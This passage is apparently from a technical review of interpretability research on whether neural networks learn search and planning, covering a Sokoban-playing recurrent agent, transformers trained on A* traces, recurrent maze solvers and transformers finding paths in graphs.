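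In their slides, Taufeeque and colleagues define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion, which is looser than their 2024 definition. The DRC fits the looser definition if "connects first, with the strongest activation" counts as a criterion. It does not fit the 2024 definition, because it can discard a shorter route without considering its length.

Another reader doubted that the network would behave as if it were maximising anything. The 13-square route can support this doubt or the opposite view. Taufeeque and colleagues take it to show that the network values a route close to completion. But a network with the intended goal could make the same choice if it compared routes imprecisely. A\* with a bad estimate also returns routes that are too long, without having a different goal. One constructed level is not enough to tell which interpretation is right.

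The range of goals is also narrow. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about earlier work at FAR AI, describes a network that marks dead ends until only the path between two points remains. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says its limited range of goals makes it a poor model of more capable mesa-optimisers. The DRC is more complex, but a similar objection applies because there is no known way to give it a different kind of goal without changing its weights.

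The DRC is therefore a mesa-optimiser in the broad sense that it learned to build and select plans that lead to a result. There is much weaker evidence that it has a goal distinct from the training reward.

### Networks trained to imitate A\*

The DRC learned to choose routes from rewards alone, without being shown how to compare their lengths. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks on the steps of A\*'s search. These networks were transformers, the type behind most language models, and they wrote their output one symbol, or *token*, at a time.

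For each training puzzle, the researchers ran A\* and recorded every position it added to its list or expanded, with the values of *g* and *h*. The network learned to write this record, called a *trace*, and then the shortest plan. The Sokoban puzzles were smaller than the DRC's, with two boxes on a 7-by-7 grid.

Lehnert and colleagues then trained the network to write shorter traces. They had it answer each training puzzle 32 times and selected the shortest answer that ended in an optimal plan. If this answer was shorter than the original record, it replaced the original in the training data. They trained the network further on the new data, then repeated the process. They called the resulting network Searchformer.

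After three rounds of training, Searchformer found an optimal plan for 93.7 percent of 200 new Sokoban puzzles. A network of the same size trained only on plans did so for 86.8 percent. When Searchformer's plan was optimal, its search trace was on average 26.8 percent shorter than the one from A\*.

Searchformer had 64 attempts at each puzzle, and Lehnert and colleagues counted a success if any of them was optimal. A\* always finds an optimal solution to these puzzles in one attempt, because the estimate they gave it never overestimates the remaining distance. They also measured the length of a search in tokens. A transformer with 45 million weights does far more arithmetic to write one token than A\* does to expand one position, so a shorter trace does not mean that Searchformer needs less computation than A\*.

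Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) built a successor, Dualformer, by leaving out parts of the traces at random during training. Sometimes they removed the record of which positions A\* had expanded, sometimes the costs as well, and sometimes the whole trace. Dualformer can answer with or without a trace. The table gives results for 1,000 new puzzles of each type, again with 64 attempts per puzzle.

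| Network | Puzzle | At least one optimal plan | At least three optimal plans | Average trace, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on plans only | 30-by-30 maze | 30.0% | 26.0% | none |
| Trained on full A\* traces | 30-by-30 maze | 93.3% | 82.4% | 1,538 |
| Dualformer, with trace | 30-by-30 maze | 97.6% | 93.2% | 854 |
| Trained on full A\* traces | Sokoban | 92.9% | 84.4% | 3,600 |
| Searchformer, third round | Sokoban | 94.5% | 91.4% | 3,283 |
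| Dualformer, with trace | Sokoban | 94.5% | 87.6% | 1,482 |

In the mazes, Dualformer found optimal plans more often than the network trained on full traces, and its traces were about 45 percent shorter. In Sokoban, it matched Searchformer with less than half as many tokens, though Searchformer more often produced at least three optimal plans. Across all its answers, Searchformer's traces were only 9 percent shorter than those of the network it started from. The 26.8 percent figure is larger partly because it covers only optimal answers and is measured against A\*.

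More than a third of Dualformer's maze training examples contained no costs. The network still found shortest routes reliably, and when it wrote no trace, it found them in 80 percent of the large mazes. It therefore does not need to write out the comparison of *g* + *h* to find the route that A\* would choose. These scores do not show whether it makes a similar comparison internally.

Guarantees like A\*'s hold on any map that meets their conditions, while the networks' success depends on their training data. Su and colleagues trained a Dualformer on 20-by-20 mazes with walls on 30 to 50 percent of the squares, and it solved every new maze of this kind that they tried. With walls on only 10 or 20 percent of the squares, which should make the mazes easier, it solved none of the 50 tested at each density. Su and colleagues suspect it failed because the descriptions of these mazes list fewer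 walls and are therefore shorter.

Searchformer's shorter traces would be evidence of more efficient search only if the network used them to search. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by training transformers on 500,000 mazes with A\* traces and writing a program to check whether each new trace followed the rules of A\*. On mazes generated like Searchformer's, the network found a legal route to the goal 56.2 percent of the time, and 81.1 percent of those routes came with a valid trace. The other routes followed traces that A\* could not have produced. Lehnert and colleagues' networks also produced many correct plans after invalid traces.

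Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the training data so that each maze came with the trace of a different maze. A network trained on these mismatched traces found a legal route in 89.1 percent of the same test mazes, far more than the network trained on the correct ones. On another type of maze, made of corridors without loops, the scores were 83.3 percent with shuffled traces, 79.9 percent with correct traces and 10.0 percent with no traces. Writing a trace helped these networks, but not because it recorded a search of the maze they were solving.

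The content of the trace can matter in a larger network. Valmeekam and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model, on A\* traces written in English. It solved 99.3 percent of a set of mazes with long corridors, and every successful answer had a valid trace. When trained on shuffled traces, it solved 76.6 percent, slightly fewer than when trained without traces.

Trace length is also an unreliable measure of how much searching a maze requires. For a network trained on corridor mazes, the rank correlation between trace length and the number of operations A\* needed was 0.98 on new corridor mazes but 0.02 on Searchformer's type of maze.

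## What extra computation and larger boards show

A search algorithm repeats one small step many times. Breadth-first search reaches squares five moves away in its fifth round. If it stops there, it has no route to a goal ten moves away, but five more rounds will find one. It also works on a map of any size, given enough time.

Waiting does not improve the moves chosen by a fixed rule of thumb. The sidestepping rule from the small grid, for example, uses only the neighbouring squares, the last move and the direction of the goal, so it picks the same move however long the agent waits. The rule can run on a larger board, but dead ends there tend to be deeper, and extra time does not help the agent escape them. A network that recognises familiar layouts would do even worse, because a larger board contains layouts it has never seen.

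Researchers can look for signs of search by giving a network more time to compute before it moves or by testing it on a larger board.

### More time before the first move

Guez and colleagues gave their networks more time by making the agent do nothing for up to its first ten steps. The board stays the same, but the network processes it again at every step and keeps updating its memory. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) call these *thinking steps*. Each one gives the DRC three more ticks.

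The DRCs that Guez and colleagues tested solved about 5 percent more medium levels when given extra thinking steps. A simpler recurrent network without the board-shaped memory did not improve. Taufeeque and colleagues found nearly the same gain, 4.7 percent, when they gave their DRC six thinking steps. Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions, as expected if the extra time lets the network plan further ahead.

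The network solved some levels only with the extra time. Without it, the agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early in these levels. In one example, the agent blocked one box's path to its target while moving another. After six thinking steps, it pushed the boxes in a different order and kept the path clear.

More thinking time can also hurt performance. In another level, six thinking steps led the agent to take a longer route with unnecessary backtracking. The network solved one level with 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more. The DRC rewrites its route at every tick, so it can replace a good plan with a bad one. Breadth-first search cannot get worse with more time, because it keeps any route it has found.

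Some mistakes persist even with more time. Taufeeque and colleagues show a level in which the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. An exhaustive search would eventually try a different target for one of them.

Explicit search can make use of far more time. Guez and colleagues tested a nine-layer, one-tick DRC on the hard levels against a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves, guided by a smaller DRC. The nine-layer network solved 80 percent of the levels in less than 48 minutes, and the tree search solved 94 percent in 10 hours. The DRC with three layers and three ticks cannot use hours of extra time to solve more levels, since its success rate on medium levels already drops slightly beyond 16 thinking steps.

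### How the plan changes while the agent waits

Bush and colleagues kept their agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games and decoded its plan after each of the 15 extra ticks. The decoded plan predicted the agent's later path and box pushes increasingly well in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the planned box routes grew longer during thinking steps.

A network can store a plan without being able to improve it in this way. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet, which has no memory between moves, on the same levels. A probe could read its future box pushes about as well as the DRC's, with an F1 score of 0.85. However, the ResNet's plan improved only from layer to layer as the network processed a single picture of the board, and it was as good at the first step as at later ones.

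The F1 score measures how closely the decoded plan matches what the agent later does, so it would also rise if the network settled on a plan that loses the level. The higher solve rate, however, shows that the plans tend to improve.

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose plans a probe could read more accurately also gained more from five thinking steps on medium levels. The correlation was strong, but many abilities improve at this stage of training, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments that edit the plan directly.

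In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, most of the benefit of thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps. After that, the benefit grew slightly on hard levels before levelling off, and slowly shrank on medium levels. The researchers speculate that the network got better at taking the time it needed on medium levels without being forced to wait.

### Walking in circles to gain time

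The DRC has no action for waiting, but its agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box, even though each step reduces its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of which started in the first five steps, and concluded that the network was "pacing" to give itself time to plan.

Two experiments tested whether the agent's cycles give the network time to think. In the first, the network received six thinking steps before its first move, and about 75 percent of the early cycles disappeared. In the second, when the agent was about to start a cycle, the cycle was replaced with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60 percent of the levels, the agent then made the same moves that had originally followed the cycle, for 30 steps or more. In those levels, the walking itself contributed little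 besides time.

The decoded plans fit this explanation. On hard levels, the plan's F1 score was 0.51 at the start of a cycle, compared with 0.68 at the same point in games where the agent was not circling. The score then rose by 0.0096 per step during cycles and 0.0060 per step otherwise. This faster rise is weaker evidence than the replacement test, because a poor plan has more room to improve.

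Taufeeque and colleagues also trained new DRCs that could wait. Each move still carried a penalty of 0.1 points, and each wait a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1. The agents waited more often when the penalty for waiting was smaller, but the total number of steps spent waiting or circling stayed roughly the same, so waiting had mostly replaced circling.

Taking six extra steps loses 0.6 points, and finishing a level earns 10. Ignoring the points for single boxes and the lower weight that training gives to later rewards, the delay improves the expected score only if it raises the chance of finishing by more than about 6 percentage points. On medium levels, six thinking steps raise it by less than that on average, so an agent that paused on every level would lose points. Pausing improves the score if the agent does it mainly on levels where it would otherwise make a fatal push.

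It is less clear that the network detects when it needs more time. A probe trained to tell whether the agent was in a cycle scored only 0.31, compared with 0.13 for always answering yes. In a level with two equally good paths, the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. An agent whose plan keeps changing would pace like this even without an internal signal to wait, and training might preserve the behaviour because the delay often prevents a mistake.

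### Longer corridors take more time

If the network uses extra time to extend its plan, it should need more time when the important part of the level is further away. Bush and colleagues tested this with the sealed-corridor trap. The agent starts next to the near box. Pushing it onto the target at the entrance takes one move but shuts the agent out of the corridor, which has another box and target at the far end.

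The researchers designed eight levels of this kind and made four versions of each, with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. They then reflected and rotated the levels and reported a total of 80 for each length, although eight designs in eight orientations make only 64. They gave the network between zero and five thinking steps before its first move.

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
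|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

The paper's text gives the corridor length in the second row as 4, presumably a mistake for 6, since the design has no corridor of length 4. Every four extra squares required about one more thinking step (three ticks).

Bush and colleagues also decoded the agent's planned path in five of the levels with 14-square corridors. After the first three ticks, the agent planned to make the tempting push. During the thinking steps, a path grew backwards from the far box towards the entrance. Once the path reached the target at the entrance, the agent planned to push the near box aside instead. The agent failed all five levels without thinking steps and solved them all when given five thinking steps.

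The delay is longer than the time information needs to cross the board. With nine layers of processing per step, the network could carry information about the far box along the full length of a 6-square corridor before the agent's first move. It still needed a thinking step to solve half of the levels with a corridor that long.

However, a slowly spreading heuristic would produce the same pattern without ever comparing two plans. Suppose a warning mark starts at the far box and spreads along the corridor by four squares per step, and the agent avoids pushing boxes onto marked squares. The mark takes longer to reach the entrance of a longer corridor, and the agent falls for the trap until it does.

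The corridor test is evidence against two simpler explanations. A rule that looked only at the squares around the near box would fail no matter how much time it had, and a network that recognised the whole trap at once would not need extra time. The decoded path is also more specific than a warning mark, because it contains the directions in which the agent will walk. But when this path reaches the entrance, it could still work like a warning that stops the push, without the network comparing how the two plans would end.

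A second entrance at the back of the corridor could help separate the two explanations. If the agent could reach the far box from behind and push it onto its target, sealing the front entrance would do no harm. A network that worked out the consequences should then push the near box straight onto its target, while one that followed the spreading warning would still push it aside.

### Boards larger than the training boards

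The DRC's convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but the network that turns their output into a move accepts only 10-by-10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced that network with a probe that reads the likely next move at every square and combines the readings into one choice. The probe has 135 parameters, while the network it replaced has about 800,000. It predicted the right action 77.9 percent of the time on medium levels.

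With this change, the researchers ran the DRC on a public collection of Sokoban levels:

| Size of the level | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| No side longer than 10 squares | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| One side longer than 10 squares | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Both sides longer than 10 squares | 64 of 484 (13%) |

The largest levels the network solved had three to four times the area of a training board. It solved 87 percent of a set made for children and none of the levels in several sets that the researchers also found difficult. The percentage solved fell on larger levels, but this is hard to interpret because those levels may also be harder in other ways. Two to four thinking steps helped a little on most sets. Further steps rarely helped, although one level needed 128.

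Zig-zag levels isolate the effect of distance better. The agent must push boxes from the left side of the board to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes, so the route is long but straightforward. The DRC solved all levels up to 15 by 15 squares, which have five lanes, and failed at 16 by 16 and above. In the larger levels, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but could not find the rest of the route. Extra thinking steps did not help, whereas a breadth-first search would have needed only a little more time.

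### Why long routes fade, and a partial repair

In the path channels paper, Taufeeque and colleagues traced this failure to a weakening of the marks that make up a route. The extension kernels copy these marks from square to square, and on large boards the marks get weaker as the route gets longer. On a 40-by-40 version of the backtrack level, the network could not extend its plan beyond about 10 to 15 squares. Training only on 10-by-10 boards had made the kernels just strong enough for short distances.

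In a simple model of this limit, a mark starts with a strength of 1 and keeps 90 percent of its strength with each square. Its strength is 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21, after 15 squares and about 0.015 after 40. More ticks do not strengthen a distant mark, because each tick recalculates it from a neighbour that is also weak. Extra ticks can therefore extend a route only as far as the mark remains strong enough to compete with other signals.

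If the kernels were 1.2 times as strong, each square would multiply the mark by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. The mark would then grow until the network's limit on activations stopped it. With a weaker starting signal that keeps only 80 percent per square, the same change would give 0.96, so the mark would still fade, but much more slowly:

| Strength kept per square | After 5 squares | After 15 squares | After 40 squares |
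|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| 0.80 × 1.2 = 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| 0.90 × 1.2 = 1.08, limited to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Taufeeque and colleagues tried this on the real network by multiplying the kernels that update its hidden state by 1.2. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 squares and the backtrack level up to 40 by 40. Without the change, it solved the backtrack level at 20 by 20 but failed at 30 by 30. The marks still faded on much larger boards, as in the second row of the table.

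A larger factor can prevent the network from backtracking, as 1.4 did on the 40-by-40 backtrack level. Activations away from the loop also changed rapidly and at random. The paper's main text says a factor of 1.4 solved a 40-by-40 level, but in the appendix, 1.2 worked on the backtrack level and 1.4 failed, so 1.2 is the better-supported figure.

The simple model suggests why the repair is delicate. If the kernels amplify marks, a wrong route can sustain itself, and the negative signal from a wall may no longer be enough to remove it.

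The repair also shows that the network did not need a new method for larger boards. Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened its existing kernels without further training or new rules. But they had to adjust the strength by hand, whereas a search algorithm needs no such adjustment.

### Maze solvers that run for longer

Other recurrent networks have generalized to much larger problems than the DRC has. These networks take a picture of a maze and return a picture with the route marked. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) used an early version of the task, with mazes of up to 13 by 13 pixels, and counted an answer as correct only if every pixel was right.

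Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested two later networks of this kind. Bansal and colleagues had introduced DT-Net in 2022, and Anil and colleagues had introduced PI-Net the same year. Both networks learned from 50,000 solved mazes of 9 by 9 pixels. They apply the same block of layers again and again:

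*u*<sub>j</sub> = *T*(*u*<sub>j−1</sub>, *d*).

Here *d* is the picture of the maze, *u*<sub>j</sub> is the network's internal state after *j* rounds, and *T* is the repeated block. A final set of layers turns the last state into the route. A user can give the network more time by running more rounds.

The training mazes had no loops, so there was only one route between any two points, and the start was always at a dead end. Knutson and colleagues changed the size of the mazes, the position of the start and the number of loops separately:

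| Test mazes | DT-Net | PI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| 9 by 9, like the training mazes | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Up to 99 by 99 | 100% correct with 3,000 rounds | Less accurate above 59 by 59 |
| 9 by 9, start allowed anywhere | 72% correct | 94% correct |
| With loops | Accuracy falls rapidly | Accuracy falls rapidly |

DT-Net looks like a search algorithm when only the size of the maze changes. It solved all 100 test mazes at 99 by 99 pixels, which have 121 times the area of the training mazes. But it failed more than a quarter of the small mazes when the start could be anywhere, and extra rounds of computation did not fix these failures or help with loops. Both networks were less accurate when the start had more openings.

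DT-Net's errors on mazes with loops suggest that it had learned something like *dead-end filling*. This method blocks every open square with only one open neighbour, except for the start and the goal, and repeats this until none are left. In a maze without loops, only the route remains. The method never removes a loop, because each square in a loop has at least two open neighbours. DT-Net also left loops in its answers. Knutson and colleagues compared it with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and with various numbers of loops, and the two gave the same output, right or wrong, in 98.8 percent of them.

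DT-Net only partly matches dead-end filling, which works from any start position, because DT-Net fails from some. PI-Net's answers also often resembled those of dead-end filling, but with parts of the path missing.

Dead-end filling benefits from more time and works on mazes of any size, yet it never compares two routes. It fills a dead-end branch one square per round, so a branch of 14 squares takes 14 rounds. The DRC's improvement with more thinking steps and its slower response to longer corridors are therefore compatible with search but cannot establish it. A maze with loops is a better test because the network has to choose between routes that all reach the goal.

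Dead-end filling also avoids the DRC's problem with fading signals. A filled square blocks the way like a wall, so the next round starts with a full-strength signal, however long the branch is.

A stable internal state is a poor sign that a network has found the right route. After 3,000 rounds, DT-Net's internal state was still switching between two points in 79 to 100 of the 100 mazes at each size up to 59 by 59, even when its answer was correct. PI-Net's state always settled at a single point, but PI-Net still got some of the larger mazes wrong.

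Knutson and colleagues suggest that such networks may learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data. Dead-end filling is enough to solve mazes without loops, so DT-Net could fit its training data without learning anything more general. When the researchers trained new networks on 9-by-9 mazes, including even a very small share of openings that create loops made the networks much more accurate overall. But the more loops the training mazes had, the worse the networks did on larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer match the networks' answers to any known algorithm.

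## How transformers represent a maze and find a path through it

The DRC and DT-Net receive a maze as an image, and their layers preserve its spatial layout, so each square already has a corresponding position in the network. A transformer that reads a written description of a maze must infer from a list of symbols which squares are connected before it can find a path.

Researchers have trained small transformers on such lists and looked inside them for a map of the maze and a method that uses the map to find a path.

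### How information moves in a transformer

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer adds something to what is already there:

*x*′ = *x* + *a* + *m*.

Here *x* is the vector for one token, *a* is what the layer's attention adds, and *m* is what a small ordinary network adds. The running total is called the *residual stream*, and later layers can read what earlier layers added to it.

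*Attention* is the only operation that moves information between tokens. Each token's vector produces a query and a key, and the better one token's query matches another token's key, the more information the first copies from the second. A layer can have several *attention heads*, which work in parallel with different weights.

A convolution carries a signal across the board one square at a time, whereas attention can copy information from any distance in a single layer. But each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. If every step of a calculation depends on the previous one, the number of layers limits how many steps the network can complete in one run through them, called a *forward pass*. The network makes one forward pass for each token it writes, then adds that token to its input for the next pass.

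### A map that the network does not always obey

In the simplest written format, each connection between two squares takes four tokens: one square, a linking symbol, the other square and a semicolon. The connections are listed in random order, followed by the start, the target and a marker showing where the route begins. The network then writes the route square by square.

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers on mazes in this format. They used linear probes to read the residual stream at the marker before the route. The marker is the same in every maze, so any information it holds about a particular maze must have arrived through attention. In the larger network, the probes could reconstruct each wall of the maze from this single token after the second layer. In the smaller network, an attention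 head in a later layer attended mainly to the squares one legal move away.

Both networks still produced routes that went through walls. In 6-by-6 mazes without loops, the larger network's routes ended at the target 99.2 percent of the time, but only 84.0 percent of its routes were legal. The smaller network, which had trained only on mazes without forks, reached the target in 94.5 percent of the same mazes and produced a legal route in 37.5 percent. The illegal routes could come from errors in the network's internal map or from a failure to use it. The probes cannot show which. Finding out would require editing the map in a way that changes the route, and early attempts to do this with linear probes failed.

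### Finding one feature for each connection

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) succeeded with a different method in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They studied two transformers, Stan and Terry, each with six layers and about 19 million weights. Stan solved 96.6 percent of its mazes and Terry 94.3 percent. The mazes had no loops.

In the first layer of both networks, some attention heads copy information about each connection to the semicolon that follows it. These heads attend to the tokens one and three positions before the semicolon, which are the two connected squares. In Stan, one head attends more to squares whose row and column numbers add up to an even number, and another attends more to those with an odd sum. Neighbouring squares always differ in this respect, so together the two heads copy information about both squares in a connection.

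To find out how the semicolon's vector stores the connection, Spies and colleagues trained a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that rebuilds a vector *h* from a large stock of fixed directions *d*, using only a few at a time:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

The constant *b* is the same for every vector. The numbers *f* are the *features*, and nearly all of them are zero for any input. The autoencoder described each 512-number vector in Stan and Terry with about 20 to 30 active features out of roughly 2,000. Replacing the original vectors with the rebuilt ones did not change the networks' behaviour, so the features had kept the information that behaviour depends on.

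Researchers have to choose in advance what a probe should detect. An autoencoder finds features without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the features represent. Spies and colleagues did this with decision trees, which make a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether feature 250 is above a certain value. They trained one tree per connection to predict whether the maze contained it, and noted which features the tree used.

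In Terry, almost every connection had its own single feature. Stan used two features for each connection, one specific to it and one that was active for all connections. Spies and colleagues think this explains why the earlier edits with linear probes failed, since editing along a single probe direction would also have disturbed the shared feature.

To check the whole procedure, they replaced the output of the first-layer heads with their average output on mazes that lacked a given connection. This changed the features that the decision trees had identified for that connection. The evidence from the attention heads and the autoencoder therefore indicates the same internal map of the maze.

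### Opening and closing a passage inside the network

Spies and colleagues added a connection by setting its feature, at every semicolon in the list, to the highest value they had seen for it, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They then let the network write its route and checked whether the network behaved as if the maze had changed. In one example, they switched on Terry's feature for the connection between squares (1,2) and (1,3), which the written maze did not contain, and Terry changed its route as if the two squares were joined.

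Across 200 examples for each connection, adding it worked more often than removing it. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks may rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent.

Stan's results are weak evidence for this asymmetry because all its removals failed for an unrelated reason. To test a removal, the researchers needed a maze with an extra connection to take away, which made the list longer than any in Stan's training. Stan learned a separate vector for each position in the list, so it had no useful vectors for the additional positions and failed on these mazes even before any edit.

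In Terry, adding a connection places a strong signal at every semicolon in the list, while removing one erases a signal normally present at only one semicolon. Removal also leaves the tokens for the two squares in the input, where later layers might still use them. The asymmetry could therefore arise because the edits differ in strength. Adding a connection at a single semicolon would be a fairer comparison.

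Stan can sometimes use a larger map than it can read from the list. Adding a connection to its internal map worked in 35 percent of cases, even though writing the same connection into the list would have made Stan fail.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

These edits show that the route depends on the map, but they do not show how the network computes the route from the map. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) traces this computation in a transformer that finds paths through trees. A tree is a graph without loops in which each node except the root has exactly one parent. Each tree in the study had 16 nodes, and no node had more than two children. The network had six layers with one attention head each. It had to write the path from the root to a given leaf, a node with no children, and it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 percent of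 15,000 new trees.

The network works up from the goal towards the root, a method called *backward chaining*. This involves no choices because each node has only one parent, whereas working down from the root would mean choosing a branch at every fork. The first layer copies the name of each parent into the token for its child, and copies the goal into the last token of the input. Each later layer can then look up one more parent and add it to the chain.

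In a small example, the root A has children B and C. B has children D and E, C has children F and G, and F has children H and I. The goal is H, and the network is at A.

| Layer | What the last token picks up | Chain so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal | H |
| 2 | The parent of H | H, F |
| 3 | The parent of F | H, F, C |
| 4 | The parent of C, where the network is now | H, F, C, A |

The chain reaches A through C, so the network writes C as its next move. On the next pass, the chain starts again from H and reaches C through F, so the network writes F. By the time the network makes its first move, the residual stream contains the rest of the route in reverse order. This is a plan in the sense used for the DRC, which also extends routes backwards from its targets.

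A path of three edges needs four layers here, so a network with *L* layers can climb *L* − 1 edges. With two layers, the chain would stop at F, and the network could not determine whether B or C leads there. Brinkmann and colleagues' network has six layers, so it can climb five edges.

They tested this account by swapping activations between trees. If the head in the fourth layer only writes the node three edges above the goal, its output from another tree with the same node in that position should work equally well. For paths of up to five edges, the swaps preserved almost all of the network's performance. Swapping gives stronger evidence than ablation because it tests what a head contributes as well as whether the network needs it. The researchers analysed only lists that run from the leaves up to the root, although the network had trained on shuffled lists.

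### What the network does when the goal is too far away

Some trees have paths longer than five edges, and the network handles them in two ways. The first is to build several chains at once. As working memory, the network uses tokens that carry no information it still needs, such as commas. Each of these *register tokens* starts a chain from a different node. If the last token holds the chain from G up through C to B, and a register token holds the chain from B up through E to A, the network can join them into a path from A to G.

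Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the contents of the register tokens with those from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away and almost none at five, but a large effect beyond that. The network therefore uses the extra chains mainly when a single chain is too short.

The second way is a rule of thumb in which the network favours children of the current node that have children of their own. The goal is always a leaf, so if it is still far away, the next step cannot be a leaf. This rule is a learned heuristic because it eliminates some wrong moves without the network tracing where the others lead. The small network therefore combines a systematic method for near goals with a heuristic for distant ones, and a test that used only short paths would not have revealed the heuristic.

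A tree has only one path between any two nodes, so backward chaining does not involve comparing routes. The experiment also cannot show how the network would handle a blockage, because removing any edge of the path leaves no other way to the goal.

### Merging sets of reachable places

Other graphs have more than one path to the goal. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) used directed acyclic graphs, in which every edge runs one way and no path returns to its starting node. Given a start and a goal, the network had to output the next node on any path between them.

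Difficulty here means how far the network has to look ahead to identify the right branch. If the path to the goal is eight steps long but every wrong branch ends after two, looking two steps ahead is enough. In ordinary random graphs, one or two steps are usually enough. A transformer trained on such graphs did badly on graphs that required looking five steps ahead, although its training data had included some. A transformer trained on an even mix of difficulties got nearly everything right.

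To see how the successful network worked, the researchers changed its attention weights one at a time and traced which ones affected the answer. They found that the network stores, for each node, a set of the nodes reachable from it. In each layer, the network can expand a node's set by copying in the set of a node it already contains. In a chain numbered 1 to 9, node 1 starts by reaching node 2. It reaches node 3 in the next layer, then node 5 by adding node 3's set, and then node 9 by adding node 5's set, so the distance doubles with each layer.

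The method explained the trained network's answers in almost all of the 2,000 test cases, and the researchers did not find it in an untrained network. But the trained network often merged smaller sets than it could have, because its six layers were more than it needed. This may be why a network trained to look ahead up to 12 steps could also look ahead 13 or 14, but no further.

Set merging is closer to search than backward chaining is, since it explores many branches at once and rejects those that do not reach the goal. It resembles breadth-first search run from every node simultaneously, except that the sets record only whether a node can reach the goal, not how far away it is. Saparov and colleagues accepted any path as correct, so training did not reward their network for choosing a short one.

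With eight layers and a fixed width, fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew. Larger networks did not learn more reliably, even on graphs with at most 31 nodes. The researchers conclude that, with standard training, scaling up transformers will not make them search robustly. However, small networks trained only on this task are weak evidence about much larger ones.

A transformer that writes out intermediate steps is less limited by its depth, because each new token brings another forward pass. When Saparov and colleagues let the network write the steps of a depth-first search, three layers were enough at every graph size they tried, though larger graphs were still harder to learn. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) applies the same idea to trees, using single-layer transformers. To get from the root to the goal, the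 network first writes the path from the goal up to the root and then reverses it.

### A shortcut that training can favour

A network with enough layers may not learn a method that uses them. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to tell which nodes of a graph are connected, directly or through others. The networks were almost perfect on random graphs with 20 nodes, but they got almost every graph wrong when the graphs were made of two separate chains of ten nodes.

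Ye and colleagues calculated how far apart two nodes can be for a simplified transformer to detect that they are connected. Its input is a table *A* with a 1 wherever two nodes are joined or are the same node, and a 0 elsewhere. An entry of *A*ᵏ, the product of *k* copies of *A*, is positive exactly when two nodes are at most *k* edges apart. The attention step multiplies three copies of its input together, so one layer can turn *A* into *A*³, and a second can turn that into *A*⁹. The researchers proved that *L* layers can handle every graph whose connected nodes are at most 3ᴸ edges apart, and that this limit is exact as long as no weight is negative.

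| Layers | Backward chaining, *L* − 1 edges | Set merging, up to 2ᴸ⁻¹ edges | Table multiplication, 3ᴸ edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 27 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 81 |
| 6 | 5 | 32 | 729 |

The simplified transformer in the last column has an advantage because it receives the connections as a table, while the other networks use their first layer to read them from a list. Even so, the method matters as much as the number of layers.

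A chain of ten nodes is nine edges long, which two layers can handle, but the networks failed on it because of what they had learned. Ye and colleagues showed that, under certain symmetry conditions, the weights of the simplified transformer split into two parts. One part passes information along edges and carries out the multiplication. The other ignores the edges and adds up totals over the whole graph, which lets the network predict that two nodes are connected if both have many neighbours. This prediction is usually right in a random graph, but it is useless when the graph consists of two separate chains.

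The training data determine whether the network relies more on the multiplication or the guess. If two connected nodes are too far apart for the multiplication to reach, only the guess can give the right answer, so training on such pairs strengthens the guess. When Ye and colleagues removed graphs with such pairs from the training data, standard two-layer transformers learned to handle the separate chains. However, they had to keep graphs with connected nodes at the maximum distance the multiplication could reach. A network that could have reached three edges did not learn to do so when it trained only on graphs whose connected nodes were at most two edges apart.

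This is a concrete reason why a network might learn a heuristic when a better method is available to it, and it applies to route finding in general. Training on examples that are too hard for the network to solve can teach it to guess rather than search.

### Shortest paths without comparing routes

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write a shortest path through graphs with 3 to 10 nodes. Most of the graphs offered several routes. The best network was right 99.42 percent of the time on new graphs. Backward chaining cannot explain this, because with two layers it could trace back only one edge.

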